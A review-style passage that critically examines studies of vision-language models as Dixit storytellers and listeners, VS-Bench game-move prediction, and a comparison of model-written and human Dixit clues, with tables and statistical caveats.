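The paper defines the listener scores as the percentage of correct votes, but several of them don't correspond to a whole number of the 252 votes each model cast, so they may have been calculated differently. Taken at face value, the scores have a margin of error of at least 6 points either way. Five of the six original models scored between 49% and 54%, too close to rank. The sixth, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored slightly below the one in three expected from guessing.

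Storytellers failed when either all or none of the listeners identified their picture. GPT-4o described a picture of small figures near a crown as "Tiny warriors battling for a golden throne", and every listener picked it out. Gemma 3 12B gave the clue "A slow climb to nowhere" for a picture with no visible connection to climbing, and no listener chose it. Mo and colleagues contrast these rounds with successes such as Gemma 3 27B's "A fleeting glimpse of a world unseen", which led one of three listeners to the right picture. But that clue would fit many of the cards in any Dixit deck, and one correct vote in three is also the most likely result when all the listeners guess at random, so a single round can't show whether a clue was well calibrated or just vague.

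### DixitBench

DixitBench's 252 multiple-choice questions test listening without a game, by asking which of six pictures a clue describes. To write the clues, Mo and colleagues had a vision-language model describe each of the 84 pictures "implicitly with a single abstract phrase". Each picture has an easy, a medium and a hard question, which differ in how similar the wrong pictures' phrases are to the right picture's phrase. Hard questions use the five pictures with the most similar phrases, medium questions draw from the 10th to the 20th most similar, and easy questions draw from the 30th to the 80th. The main results cover only the 168 easy and hard questions. Random guessing scores 16.7%.

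| Model | Easy | Hard | Both | Both, each picture scored separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.57% | 72.62% | 75.60% | 59.55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.48% | 64.29% | 64.89% | 57.32% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 70.24% | 55.95% | 63.10% | 54.09% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.10% | 61.90% | 62.50% | 54.32% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 58.33% | 57.14% | 57.74% | 48.27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 39.05% | 34.29% | 36.67% | 20.33% |

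On average, the models scored only 4.8 points lower on the hard questions than on the easy ones, and for three of them the difference was a single question out of 84. One likely reason is that the researchers measured similarity between phrases, while the models had to compare a phrase with pictures, and two pictures can inspire similar phrases but look very different. The easy and hard versions of a question also share the same clue, so if a model misreads the clue, changing the incorrect pictures may not help it much.

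The ranking is less certain than it appears in the table. Mo and colleagues repeated the test with the pictures in new orders, and Gemma 3 27B scored between 70.8% and 76.2% in three runs, compared with 62.5% in the main results. In one of those runs it beat GPT-4o. It scored 57.7% in another run, which used the same temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's answers are) as the main results. The order of the pictures seems to affect some models' answers. Gemma 3 12B chose the first position in 72 of 252 questions, when an even spread would be 42.

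For the last column of the table, the model saw one picture at a time and scored how well it fitted the clue from 0 to 100. The picture with the highest score counted as its answer. Every model did 8 to 16 points worse this way, and wrong pictures often received scores of 70 or more. The models could often pick the best fit from several pictures, but they could not reliably rate how well a single picture fitted.

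These results have a correlation of 0.947 with listener scores in the arena, which is the main evidence that a listener needs only to match clues with pictures. DixitBench tests only this matching, because the model that wrote its clues was describing a picture and wasn't trying to divide an audience or win points.

However, much of that correlation comes from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which scores far below the other models on both tests. Mo and colleagues report that the correlation falls to 0.770 without it. With only six models left in this analysis, including the 72-billion-parameter Qwen, the 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.97. The results therefore show that a model that can't match clues to pictures does badly in both settings, but they don't establish that DixitBench can rank competent listeners.

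Even a firm correlation wouldn't prove that arena listeners ignore the storyteller, because the two scores would also rise together if stronger models were better at both matching and reasoning about other players. A better test would use rounds where the two strategies lead to different votes, such as those where one card fits the clue so obviously that a sensible storyteller would have avoided it. Mo and colleagues recorded every round, so someone could check this without running new games.

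### Good listeners, poor storytellers

Mo and colleagues conclude that the models are good at working out what a clue refers to but poor at writing clues with the right amount of ambiguity. They expect that closing this gap will require models to represent theory of mind and ambiguity explicitly.

There is a good case that the models do poorly as storytellers because they struggle to anticipate other players' choices. GPT-4o, the most accurate model on DixitBench, scored with only 16 of its 84 clues. Poor image recognition can't be the reason, because the same models played both roles with the same pictures. Ignorance of the goal can't be the reason either, because the prompt stated it. A storyteller has to anticipate how three other players will choose among cards it mostly hasn't seen, while a listener only has to compare the options on the table. If the problem were a lack of general ability,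 larger models should tell better stories, but they did not in the Qwen family.

That last argument is the weakest. Mo and colleagues call the results for Qwen2.5-VL, tested at 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters, evidence of a "structural limitation" in current vision-language models. If the largest model had 84 turns like the others, the three gave 12, 13 and 4 successful clues, and chance alone would produce a gap as big as the one between 13 and 4 about one time in 25. But the paper doesn't give the largest model's number of turns or its opponents, and its 4.76% success rate could equally be one success in 21 turns, which would mean very little. Listener scores jumped between the 7 and 32 billion models, then stayed level between the 32 and 72 billion models (50.79% and 49.21% in the arena, 63.10% and 61.90% on DixitBench). The two Gemma models show the reverse of the claimed pattern, with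 nearly identical listener scores and more successful clues from the larger one. Three sizes of one model family, tested once, can't establish a limit on vision-language models in general.

The percentages for the two roles are also hard to compare because they measure different things. The paper compares the best listener's 75.6% accuracy with a 78% failure rate for storytellers. A perfect listener would score 100% on DixitBench, but a storyteller facing three independent, interchangeable listeners can't expect to succeed more than 75% of the time. A fairer benchmark for storytellers is the 60% success rate that people achieved in the four-player rounds Kommers and colleagues sampled, which is still far above the models' 22%. Better listeners also make storytellers fail more often when the clues are already too clear, so part of the gap between the roles would appear even if the clues never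 changed.

### Copies of the same model at the table

The human storytellers in those 60% of rounds had human listeners. In DixitArena, a storyteller may have faced several copies of one model, which tend to vote alike, so it was less likely that some but not all of them would pick the storyteller's card.

The paper doesn't list who sat where, but each match probably had two models with two seats each. There were 21 matches, which equals the 15 possible pairs of different models plus the 6 pairings of a model with itself. One of the paper's examples also mentions a "same-model listener". If so, a storyteller in a match between different models faced one copy of itself and two copies of its opponent, while in a match against itself, all three listeners were copies. Each model would have had 60 storyteller turns against other models and 24 against only itself.

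In the extreme case where copies of a model always vote the same way, a storyteller could never score in the 24 turns against copies of itself. In the other 60, it would score whenever the two models disagreed. If each model independently had an even chance of finding the target, they would disagree half the time. The storyteller would then average 30 successes in 84 turns (36%), compared with 63 if all the listeners voted independently. Gemma 3 27B had 27 successes and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 26, which in this extreme case would be close to the best possible result for a storyteller that treats the listeners as interchangeable.

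Real copies don't always agree, so the true ceiling is between 36% and 75%. A storyteller that knew how the other model interprets pictures could also exceed that ceiling by writing clues for only one of the two models, but the storyteller wasn't told which models were listening.

The totals give another sign that listeners voted together. If the listener scores are shares of correct votes, they average 48%. Independent listeners with that accuracy on every clue would split in 75% of rounds, with some finding the target and others missing it, but in the arena they split in 22%. On the same assumption, everyone found the target in 33% to 41% of rounds and nobody did in 37% to 45%. Listeners who think alike would produce this pattern, but so would storytellers whose clues are sometimes obvious and sometimes impenetrable, and the published totals can't distinguish between the two explanations.

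Mo and colleagues removed one listener at a time and found that the storytellers' scores hardly changed. This rules out a single unusual listener dominating the results, but not a group that votes alike. It would be useful to compare matches that a model played against itself with the rest. Overall points don't help with this, because a round in DixitArena awards 9 points in total when the listeners are unanimous and 8 or 10 when they split. Balepur and colleagues asked a related question, whether models from one family understand each other better because they share training data, but left it for later work.

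Copies can't fully explain the results, because all the models faced a similar mix of listeners and Gemma 3 27B still had more than twice as many successes as Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The storytellers' failures could reflect weak theory of mind, but the models may also misjudge how well a clue fits its card. A storyteller has to judge this before the decoys are on the table, with no other cards to compare, and the separate scores on DixitBench show that the models were bad at this kind of judgement. They could therefore fail as storytellers even if they understand that listeners will vote by fit.

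GPT-4o correctly answered 80.5% of DixitBench questions about metaphorical pictures and 63.4% of those about literal ones. Gemma 3 27B, the best storyteller in the arena, did better on the literal pictures. Mo and colleagues argue that metaphorical pictures require the same abstract reasoning as a good clue, but skill with those pictures doesn't seem to be what made Gemma a good storyteller.

### Newer models at mixed tables

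In their main tournament, Ahuja and colleagues avoided having copies of the same model play each other. Each of the 100 games had four different models, drawn from a group of seven. They again told the storyteller to give a clue that only some players would get. Each model gave roughly 210 clues, so the percentages of partial success have a margin of error of 6 or 7 points either way.

| Storyteller | Some listeners found the target | All found it | None found it |
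|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 39.9% | 52.3% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 59.3% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.3% | 71.8% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5 | 24.3% | 74.7% | 0.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.1% | 72.4% | 3.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.8% | 74.4% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 22.5% | 75.6% | 1.8% |

Most of these models did no better than the average in DixitArena, even though several were newer and stronger. The reason is much clearer here: between half and three-quarters of all clues were so plain that everyone found the card, while clues that nobody understood were rare. For a picture of a many-headed dragon, for example, GPT-5 wrote "Too many heads of department", a joke that makes the card easy to identify.

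GPT-5's results can be explained without assuming that listeners tend to agree. Three independent listeners who each found the target 91% of the time would all be right in 75% of rounds and split in 25%, which is almost exactly what happened. Mixed listeners can also split. When Kommers and colleagues showed clues written by people to a panel of four different models, the panel split on 60.5% of them. The finding that models make poor storytellers therefore still holds after the change of listeners, at least for these seven models. The explanation is now simpler, because the models mostly gave too much away.

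The tournaments also give some support to the other half of the claim, that storytelling lags behind listening. GPT-5 earned the most points from correct votes but was one of the weaker storytellers. Gemma 3 27B, the only open model among the seven, was among the weakest listeners but had the highest rate of partial success. Its clues were also the most likely to be understood by nobody. It may have a better sense of its audience, or it may just write vaguer clues, which helps when the other models' clues are too clear.

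Ahuja and colleagues also ran games with copies, though for a different purpose. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each played 20 three-player games against two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their rates of partial success fell to about 7%. Some of the drop was to be expected, because two listeners can split in fewer ways than three, and with only three cards on the table each listener chooses between two. If GPT-5's clues had been as clear as before and the two listeners independent, its rate would have been about 17%. The easier choice and the listeners' similarity together account for the rest of the drop, but their effects can't be separated in this study.

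The researchers then repeated the games but gave the models a memory of the last three rounds, so that a storyteller could see the result of its previous clue.

| Storyteller | Partial success without memory | With memory | All found it, without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.9% | 6.8% | 92.6% | 90.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.0% | 16.8% | 91.2% | 81.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.7% | 19.1% | 92.1% | 76.4% |

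Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 more than doubled their success, while GPT-5 didn't change. The points they earned suggest about six storytelling turns per game, or 120 per condition, which makes the two improvements unlikely to be luck. This is the closest any of these tournaments comes to showing that models adjust to their listeners. But improving doesn't require predicting anyone's vote, because a storyteller that has just seen both listeners find its card can give a slightly vaguer clue next time. Even with that feedback, both listeners found the card for at least three-quarters of the models' clues.

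## Predicting other players' next moves in visual games

In *VS-Bench*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed fifteen vision-language models a game in progress and asked them to name the other player's next action. None of the Dixit tournaments asked models to predict votes in this way. The models also played the same games, so we can compare how well they predict with how well they play.

### The ten games

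Three of the games are cooperative, four are competitive and three are mixed-motive.

| Game | What the players do | Who made the moves to be predicted | Whom the model plays with |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperative** | | | |
| Hanabi | Build stacks of cards without seeing their own hands | Doubao 1.5 Thinking Pro | A copy of itself |
| Overcooked | Cook and serve soup as two chefs | People | A copy of itself |
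| Knights Archers Zombies | Kill zombies as a knight and an archer | o4-mini, Doubao | Presumably a copy of itself |
| **Competitive** | | | |
| Breakthrough | Race identical pawns across a board | A search program | Another search program |
| Kuhn poker | Bet on which of two cards is higher | Programs playing equilibrium strategies | A program of the same kind |
| Atari Pong | Hit a ball past the other's paddle | o4-mini, Doubao | The game's built-in bot |
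| Multi-agent Particle Environment (MPE) | Block a charging player from a target | o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Doubao | A charger that follows a fixed rule |
| **Mixed-motive** | | | |
| Coin Dilemma | Collect coins, some of which belong to the other player | Programs following fixed rules | A copy of itself |
| Monster Hunt | Eat apples alone or defeat a monster together | Programs following fixed rules | A copy of itself |
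| Battle of the Colors | Meet on a red block or a blue one | Programs following fixed rules | A copy of itself |

In Hanabi, the model gets a picture of the stacks, the discards, its partner's five cards and the backs of its own. Under every card, the picture lists the colours and numbers still possible given the hints so far. The model has to predict the partner's next action, which can be playing a particular card, discarding one, or giving a hint about a colour or number. An answer is right if it matches what the partner did, and random guessing is right 8.8% of the time.

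Kuhn poker uses only a king, a queen and a jack. Each player puts one chip in the pot and gets one card, and then they take turns passing or betting a second chip. A player who passes after a bet loses the pot, and otherwise the higher card wins. The model sees its own card and the chips and must predict whether the opponent will pass or bet.

Coin Dilemma takes place on a five-by-five grid with a red player, a blue player and coins of both colours. A player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but taking a coin of the other player's colour makes the other player lose 2 points. The model has to predict whether the other player will move up, down, left or right, or stay put. Any action that leads to the correct position counts as correct, so pushing against a wall is equivalent to staying put. Suppose the red player is two steps from a blue coin on the left and three steps from a red coin on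 the right. A red player who takes the nearest coin will go left, while one who leaves blue coins alone will go right. The picture also shows how often each player has taken coins of each colour, which gives the model some evidence about the player's strategy.

### How the prediction questions were made

Each game has 400 prediction questions. For Hanabi, Xu and colleagues used moves by Doubao 1.5 Thinking Pro, a ByteDance reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. They kept plays, discards and hints in a ratio of 2 to 3 to 4, roughly as in human games, and spread the questions evenly across the two seats and throughout the game.

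The Overcooked questions come from recordings of people playing, and each shows four consecutive frames. Xu and colleagues limited "stay" to 10% of the actions to keep the situations realistic and control the mix of correct answers. The Breakthrough moves come from a program that searches three to six moves ahead. The Kuhn poker questions come from games between three versions of an equilibrium strategy, which differ in how often they bluff with a jack.

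In Coin Dilemma, one rule is to always take the nearest coin and the other is to take only coins of the player's own colour. A quarter of the questions come from games between two own-colour players and a quarter from games between two nearest-coin players. The rest come from mixed pairs, including some with a player who moves at random. Monster Hunt and Battle of the Colors have similar rules, such as "always move towards the closest apple" or "go to the middle and wait for the other player".

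People therefore made the moves in only one of the ten games, language models in four, and programs with a fixed method in five.

### Seeing, predicting and playing

Xu and colleagues measured perception, prediction and return separately. Perception is the share of basic facts about a picture, such as what is on each square, that a model reports correctly. Prediction is the share of next actions it gets right. Return is its result in play, on a scale where a random player scores 0 and a very strong reference player scores 100.

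OpenAI's o3 scored highest on all three measures, with 84.9% for perception, 46.6% for prediction and a return of 31.4. Random guessing would get 23.0% of the predictions right. All fifteen models beat that on average, but four played worse than the random player.

Twenty-six college students played the ten games with the same pictures and the same number of attempts as the models. Their average return was 62.7, twice o3's, and o3 outscored 12.9% of the human results. The students were not asked to predict moves, so we don't know how well people would do on the prediction questions.

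Results differ widely between games, which the averages don't show. The last column of the table, calculated for this report from the published scores, shows how closely the models' ranking by prediction matches their ranking by return, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With only fifteen models, a value below about 0.5 could easily be due to chance.

| Game | Random guess | Best prediction | Best return | Human return | Rank correlation |
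|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanabi | 8.8% | 61.2% (o3) | 56.7 (Doubao Thinking) | 72.9 | 0.81 |
| Overcooked | 16.7% | 40.5% (o3) | 17.1 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 87.9 | −0.05 |
| Knights Archers Zombies | 16.2% | 46.0% (Qwen-VL-Max) | 29.5 (o3) | 84.2 | −0.04 |
| Breakthrough | 4.2% | 29.0% (o3) | 65.0 (o3) | 100.0 | 0.72 |
| Kuhn poker | 50.0% | 67.0% (o3) | 72.9 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 7.6 | 0.58 |
| Atari Pong | 33.3% | 44.8% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 8.6 (o3) | 66.5 | −0.16 |
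| MPE | 19.5% | 35.8% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1) | 39.4 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 22.4 | 0.73 |
| Coin Dilemma | 25.4% | 63.0% (UI-TARS 1.5) | 33.1 (UI-TARS 1.5) | 38.1 | 0.18 |
| Monster Hunt | 29.3% | 57.5% (o3) | 24.9 (UI-TARS 1.5) | 66.0 | 0.58 |
| Battle of the Colors | 26.5% | 61.5% (o3) | 33.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 81.7 | 0.59 |

Each prediction score is based on 400 questions, so it has a margin of error of up to 5 points either way. The returns are much less certain because most come from only ten games per model. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average return of 32.9 in Hanabi has a standard deviation of 35.5. The paper also reports o3's return in Breakthrough as 65.0 in its main table but 80.0 in its appendix.

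People did far better than the models at Overcooked, Pong and Knights Archers Zombies, where players have to move and react. The best models beat the human average only in Kuhn poker and MPE.

Xu and colleagues' conclusion that the models see well enough for the harder tasks is doubtful for some games. GPT-4.1 got 67.0% of the squares right in Breakthrough, so it misread about 21 of the 64 squares on a typical board. Even o3 misread six of the twenty squares in Overcooked. Misread pictures probably led to some of the wrong predictions, and most models did somewhat better when text descriptions replaced the pictures.

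All of these models predate September 2025, and Xu and colleagues left out Claude 4 Opus because testing it would have cost more than $1,000. An earlier version, *VS-Bench* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), had eight games and fourteen models, of which o4-mini was the best at both prediction (47.8%) and play (24.3). In May 2026 the project's online leaderboard still listed only those fourteen, so there are no VS-Bench scores for 2026 models. *RTSGameBench* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) uses real-time strategy games, where models must coordinate with allies and adapt to opponents while seeing only part of the map.

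### What step-by-step reasoning added

Reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet make better use of what it saw. With its reasoning mode on, the model predicted 40.4% of moves, up from 29.6% with it off, and its return rose from −0.6 to 18.1. Its perception score hardly changed (81.1% with reasoning and 80.5% without).

Xu and colleagues also told the nine models without a reasoning mode to think step by step before acting. They report a significant improvement in the three games where they tried this. The models' average return rose from 0.2 to 1.4 in Hanabi, from 0.6 to 5.0 in Breakthrough and from 6.0 to 10.0 in Monster Hunt, but their performance was still close to random play.

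With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4.1 predicted 49.8% of its partner's moves in Hanabi instead of 23.0%, but this didn't improve its return, which was 0.0 both times. A Hanabi team scores nothing if it plays three wrong cards, and a player can predict a partner's moves without knowing which of their own cards are safe to play.

### The Hanabi error

One common mistake in the Hanabi predictions looks a lot like failing a false-belief test. In an example from the paper, the red stack has reached 1, so it needs the red 2 next. The partner is holding that card, which is visible to the model, and the model predicts that the partner will play it.

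But the partner can't see that card. Without enough hints to identify it, a sensible partner would wait, because playing it would risk one of the team's three lives. The model's answer relies on information the partner doesn't have, like that of the child who points to the box because the marble is there. To predict the partner's move correctly, the model has to use only what the partner knows.

Sally has a false belief about the marble, whereas the Hanabi partner just doesn't know what the card is. The picture also lists what the hints have revealed about each card, so the model only has to read and use that list, rather than remember who was in the room when something changed.

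The model may also have made this error because it misread the list. Most of the models reported between 72% and 80% of the facts in a Hanabi picture correctly, and nearly all of those facts concern the cards and what the players know about them. A model that misreads a hint could make the same wrong prediction even if it understands that its partner can't see the card. The model's printed reasoning in this example makes misreading less likely, because it goes through the partner's cards by colour and number and never mentions hints. But this is only one example, and Xu and colleagues don't say how often the error occurs.

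Doubao 1.5 Thinking Pro made the moves in the Hanabi questions, so when it took the test it was predicting its own moves. It could in principle have worked out what it would do in its partner's position. It predicted 32.8% of the moves correctly, while o3 predicted 61.2% of the same moves, so the moves were fairly predictable. Doubao's lower score is consistent with a failure to put itself in the partner's position, although weaker reasoning about the game in general could also explain it.

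A cleaner test in Hanabi would use pairs of positions that differ only in whether the partner has received the crucial hint. A model that keeps track of the partner's knowledge should predict the play only if the partner has received the hint. Both positions would be equally hard to see and remember, so the test would control for those demands, as the false photograph did for the Sally story.

Models have difficulty keeping track of hints even without pictures. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) had 17 language models play Hanabi in text. Scores fell by 2.7 on average when the game program stopped supplying the deductions that follow from the hints and the models had to work them out from earlier turns. Even o3 and Grok-3 lost track of the game state.

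### What a correct prediction shows

Xu and colleagues describe next-action prediction as a measure of theory of mind. I think this overstates what most of the ten games test. Only Hanabi and Kuhn poker hide anything from either player. In the other eight, both players see the whole board, so the model never has to consider that the other player might know less than it does or believe something false, though it may still have to work out what the other player wants.

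Even that is often unnecessary. In Breakthrough, the right answer is the move a search program ranks highest, so a model can find it by looking for a good move. In Pong, a paddle usually follows the ball, so a model can often predict the paddle's next move from the ball alone.

Kuhn poker does have hidden cards, but a model can do well without reasoning about them. Under the equilibrium strategies that produced the questions, players pass in about 66% of all positions. If the 400 questions are a fair sample of play, always answering "pass" would do about as well as the four best models, which scored between 65% and 67%. Even a perfect reasoner who knew the strategies would be right only about 72% of the time, because the opponent's card is hidden and the strategies include random bluffs.

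Nobody could predict every move, because some came from language models whose choices involve chance and some from players who moved at random. The prediction scores therefore shouldn't be judged against 100%. Without human scores or a calculated maximum score for each game, we can't tell how much of the gap between o3's 46.6% and 100% reflects poor reasoning.

The mixed-motive games come closer to testing whether a model can infer a player's aim, because selfish and unselfish players can make different moves from the same position. However, the two often make the same move, for example when the nearest coin is also their own colour. The positions where their moves differ are the informative ones, so it would help to score them separately.

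Observers can easily read too much into these moves. Xu and colleagues give an example of a failed prediction in Monster Hunt, where a model expects the red player to move up to an apple. The player goes down instead, "to flee from the monster", as they put it. But none of the rules they list for these players involves fleeing. The player was probably heading to the middle or a corner to wait, or moving at random. If the people who wrote the rules can see a motive that isn't there, a model can also explain a player's aims convincingly but wrongly, or guess the move correctly for a reason unrelated to the player.

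### Good predictors and good players

Across all ten games, models that were better at predicting other players' moves also tended to play better, with a rank correlation of 0.86 between the two averages. The same five models, all reasoning models, ranked in the top five on both.

This doesn't show that prediction made them play well. Return also has a rank correlation of 0.70 with perception, so general ability could explain much of the pattern, as it could in the Dixit tournaments. Among the other ten models, the correlation between prediction and return drops to 0.57, which could be chance.

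In four of the games, prediction accuracy has no clear relation to return. In Pong, o3 had the best return but correctly predicted only 25.8% of moves, fewer than a random guesser. Qwen-VL-Max was the best predictor in Knights Archers Zombies but played worse than a random player. In Monster Hunt, where the overall relation is stronger, Qwen2.5-VL-72B predicted slightly below chance and still earned a return of 19.6, not far from o3's 24.0. Qwen2.5-VL-72B tended to go after the monster, which earns a high return when both players do it, while o3 tended to eat apples alone.

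This is partly because the models didn't play the games with the players whose moves they predicted. In Hanabi, they predicted Doubao's moves but played with copies of themselves. In Breakthrough, they predicted one search program's moves and played against another. In Kuhn poker, the opponent's strategy can't be exploited, so a model gains nothing by predicting it and only has to avoid its own blunders.

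Some models also ignored their opponents. In Breakthrough, they kept advancing their own pieces even when the opponent was one move from winning. They might still have predicted the winning move if asked.

Return also depends on a model's goal. In Coin Dilemma, o3 predicted 59.2% of moves, the second-best score, but its return was −0.4. Two copies of o3 took each other's coins, and each lost more than it gained. When Xu and colleagues told o3 to collect only coins of its own colour, its average score rose from −0.3 to 11.2 points, compared with 27.9 for the reference players. The low return came mostly from selfish play, which better prediction wouldn't have fixed.

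To find out whether a model acts on its predictions, researchers need to test its predictions and its moves with the same partner in the same game. *LLM-Hanabi* (2025) does this in text with five players. As they play, models state what they think a hint means and how others will interpret it, and the researchers compare the quality of those statements with the team's final score.

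## Models' clues compared with people's

In the tournaments, models wrote clues mostly for other models, so the scores don't show how their clues differ from people's. In September 2026, Kommers and colleagues compared the two directly by having six models write new clues for cards that people had played in real games of Dixit, then rating all the clues on the same scales. People often alluded to songs, films and books, while the models mostly described the picture, and many of their descriptions fitted only one card on the table.

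### The archive, the models and the two prompts

The human clues come from boiteajeux.net, a site for playing board games online. Vatsakis and colleagues released an archive of 116,226 Dixit rounds from the site, covering July 2012 to September 2021 and the 84 cards of the original game. They removed clues that were only web addresses and nearly all non-English clues. For each round, the archive lists the clue, the cards on the table, the target and the votes. Hendrix and Spronck had built their guessing program on an earlier, smaller collection from the same site.

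Kommers and colleagues kept only the 19,407 rounds with five players, dropped six with inconsistent records and sampled 350 of the rest. Each round included a target, the four decoys the listeners had played and the storyteller's clue.

The six models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. They are GLM-4.6V-Flash (9 billion parameters), Kimi-VL (16 billion), Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3.8-27B, ERNIE-4.5-VL (28 billion) and Qwen3.5-35B. Each model saw only the target card and had to write a clue of three to six words for it.

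The models wrote one clue per card under each of two prompts, which the paper calls "minimal" and "social cognition", for a total of 4,200 clues. The minimal prompt explains how a round works and says that some, but not all, of the other players should find the target. The social cognition prompt includes the same instructions and adds that the answer shouldn't be obvious and that the clue should use emotions, metaphors, allusions and other figurative language that could apply to several cards. It also tells the model to think about how the other players will perceive the clue and to aim for one that exactly two of the four will solve.

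### Rating clues instead of counting votes

Kommers and colleagues dropped the game's own scoring because vague clues had succeeded by luck in their pilot studies. They think such luck matters less when people play socially, but here it made some of the models' worst clues look like successes.

The researchers also checked whether their panel of four small models could stand in for human listeners. On 200 four-player rounds with human clues, the panel split about as often as the original players had, but largely on different clues. A simulation in the paper estimated that the two audiences' outcomes would match in about 61% of rounds if both found the same clues easy or hard, but they matched only about as often as expected by chance. Researchers can use such a panel to compare large groups of clues, but not to judge individual ones.

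The researchers therefore had coders rate each clue on four scales:

| Scale | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Too vague to settle on any card | Suggests a plausible target but leaves real doubt | Fits exactly one card |
| Situatedness (cultural knowledge needed) | None beyond ordinary English | Widely shared, such as a famous story | Specialised, such as a line from one film |
| Literalness | Describes nothing in the picture | Mixed or unclear | Mostly describes what is visible |
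| Figurativeness | Entirely literal | Mixed or unclear | Mostly metaphor or allusion |

Literalness and figurativeness are separate scales because a clue can be both literal and figurative. "David and Goliath", for a card with a large figure and a small one, is highly figurative but also refers to a visible difference in size.

The coders saw each clue with all five cards. They didn't know which card was the target or whether a person or a model had written the clue. They first picked the card they thought was the target and then rated the clue. Since coders can miss an allusion, one person looked up every clue and noted any song, film or other work it referred to. For example, "Colors of the wind..." is a song from *Pocahontas*, and the player who used it thought the woman on the card resembled the heroine. A coder who didn't know the song could take the clue as a loose description of a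 colourful, windy scene.

Because the coders don't know the target, the calibration scale measures how definite a clue seems rather than whether it leads players to the right card. A clue that perfectly describes a decoy counts as over-specific, and one based on a misreading of the target can count as calibrated.

### Ratings by people

Five of the paper's authors coded 150 clues: 78 by people, 35 by Gemma 3 27B and 37 by Qwen3.5-35B. Both models had received the social cognition prompt. These are the average ratings:

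| Scale | People | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3.5-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1.93 | 2.01 | 2.75 |
| Situatedness | 1.82 | 1.18 | 1.12 |
| Literalness | 1.55 | 1.86 | 2.55 |
| Figurativeness | 2.37 | 2.25 | 1.64 |

The two models together averaged 2.39 for calibration, significantly above the human average of 1.93, so their clues left less room for doubt. But Qwen accounts for nearly all of this difference, and Gemma's average is not significantly different from the human one. Both models scored near the bottom of the scale for their use of cultural knowledge.

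The paper reports high agreement among the coders, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.86 and 0.93 (1 is perfect agreement). These values probably describe the five coders' average ratings, because individual coders agreed much less. One coder's calibration ratings correlated at only 0.60 with the average of the other four, which implies a correlation of about 0.46 between any two coders. The group averages in the table are still fairly dependable, but a single coder's rating of a clue is not.

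The coders had also designed the scales after noticing, in an informal look at the clues, that people made cultural references and models did not. They coded without being told who had written each clue, but somebody expecting that difference could often guess whether a clue like "Let it go" came from a person or a model.

### Thirteen clues for one card

"Let it go" is the human clue in one of the paper's examples. The target shows a woman in a long cloak in the snow, and three of the four listeners found it. The models wrote the following clues for the same card, with the calibration rating in brackets:

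| Model | Minimal prompt | Social cognition prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | A woman in a long blue cloak (3) | The lone wanderer in the vast, silent expanse (2) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Girl in green coat in snow (3) | Cold winds of change are coming (2) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Long hair blowing in wind (3) | Walking through frozen tears (2) |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL | A figure in a long cloak (3) | A lonely wanderer in a long coat (3) |
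| Kimi-VL | A woman with a head injury (2) | a beacon of hope amidst despair (2) |
| Gemma 3 27B | Lost in wintry contemplation (2) | Lost in quiet contemplation (2) |

"Let It Go" is a song from the film *Frozen*. A listener who knows the film can connect the song with the snow and find the card. The words don't mention the woman or the weather, so a listener who doesn't know the film could match them to any picture of somebody dropping or releasing something. The clue can therefore separate listeners who know the film from those who don't, whereas anyone who can see the cards will find the right one from "A woman in a long blue cloak."

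The clues under the social cognition prompt are vaguer, but in a different way from the human clue. They name a mood that the card shares with others, and they don't depend on any particular knowledge. Only Kimi-VL's clue mentions a head injury, so the model probably misread the picture, but the coders still rated the clue as calibrated.

Hendrix and Spronck also found that people avoid plain description by hiding an object in an unrelated phrase, such as "is your file in the cloud?" for a card with a cloud. Other clues rename something in the picture, such as "vampire" for a man in a top hat, or use a word associated with the new name, such as "Transylvania".

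### The comparison of 4,200 clues

Rating thousands of clues was too much work for five people, so Kommers and colleagues gave the same instructions to two models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. On the 150 clues that people had rated, each model's ratings had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.79 with the human average, depending on the scale. One person's ratings agreed with the other people's about as closely.

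Under the minimal prompt, every model wrote clues that were clearly more specific than people's. Both coders rated 28% of Gemma's clues as over-specific, 41% of Kimi-VL's and 93% of GLM's, compared with 2% of the human clues for the same cards. Size doesn't explain the ranking, because although the smallest model, GLM, did worst, the second smallest, Kimi-VL, did second best. The two Qwen models also had almost identical ratings despite differing in size, generation and architecture.

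The coders judged that 43% of human clues required some cultural knowledge, including 11% that required specialised knowledge. Only 3.9% of model clues required any, across all models and both prompts. The human share may be an underestimate, because the Gemini models may have missed some allusions. They gave the 350 human clues an average situatedness score of 1.46, whereas the human coders gave the 78 clues they rated an average of 1.82.

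The models' clues also resembled one another more than people's did. Kommers and colleagues compared clues on twelve surface features, such as length, word frequency and how concrete the words are. On these features combined, two randomly chosen human clues were about one and a half times as far apart as two model clues. Each model had its own narrow style. Some of this similarity comes from the design, because the prompts asked the models for three to six words while people could write clues of any length. The study also compared only six models with a large number of people. Hendrix and Spronck counted 4,222 players in their smaller collection, and one person's clues may be much less varied than those of thousands.

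### Decoys chosen for a different clue

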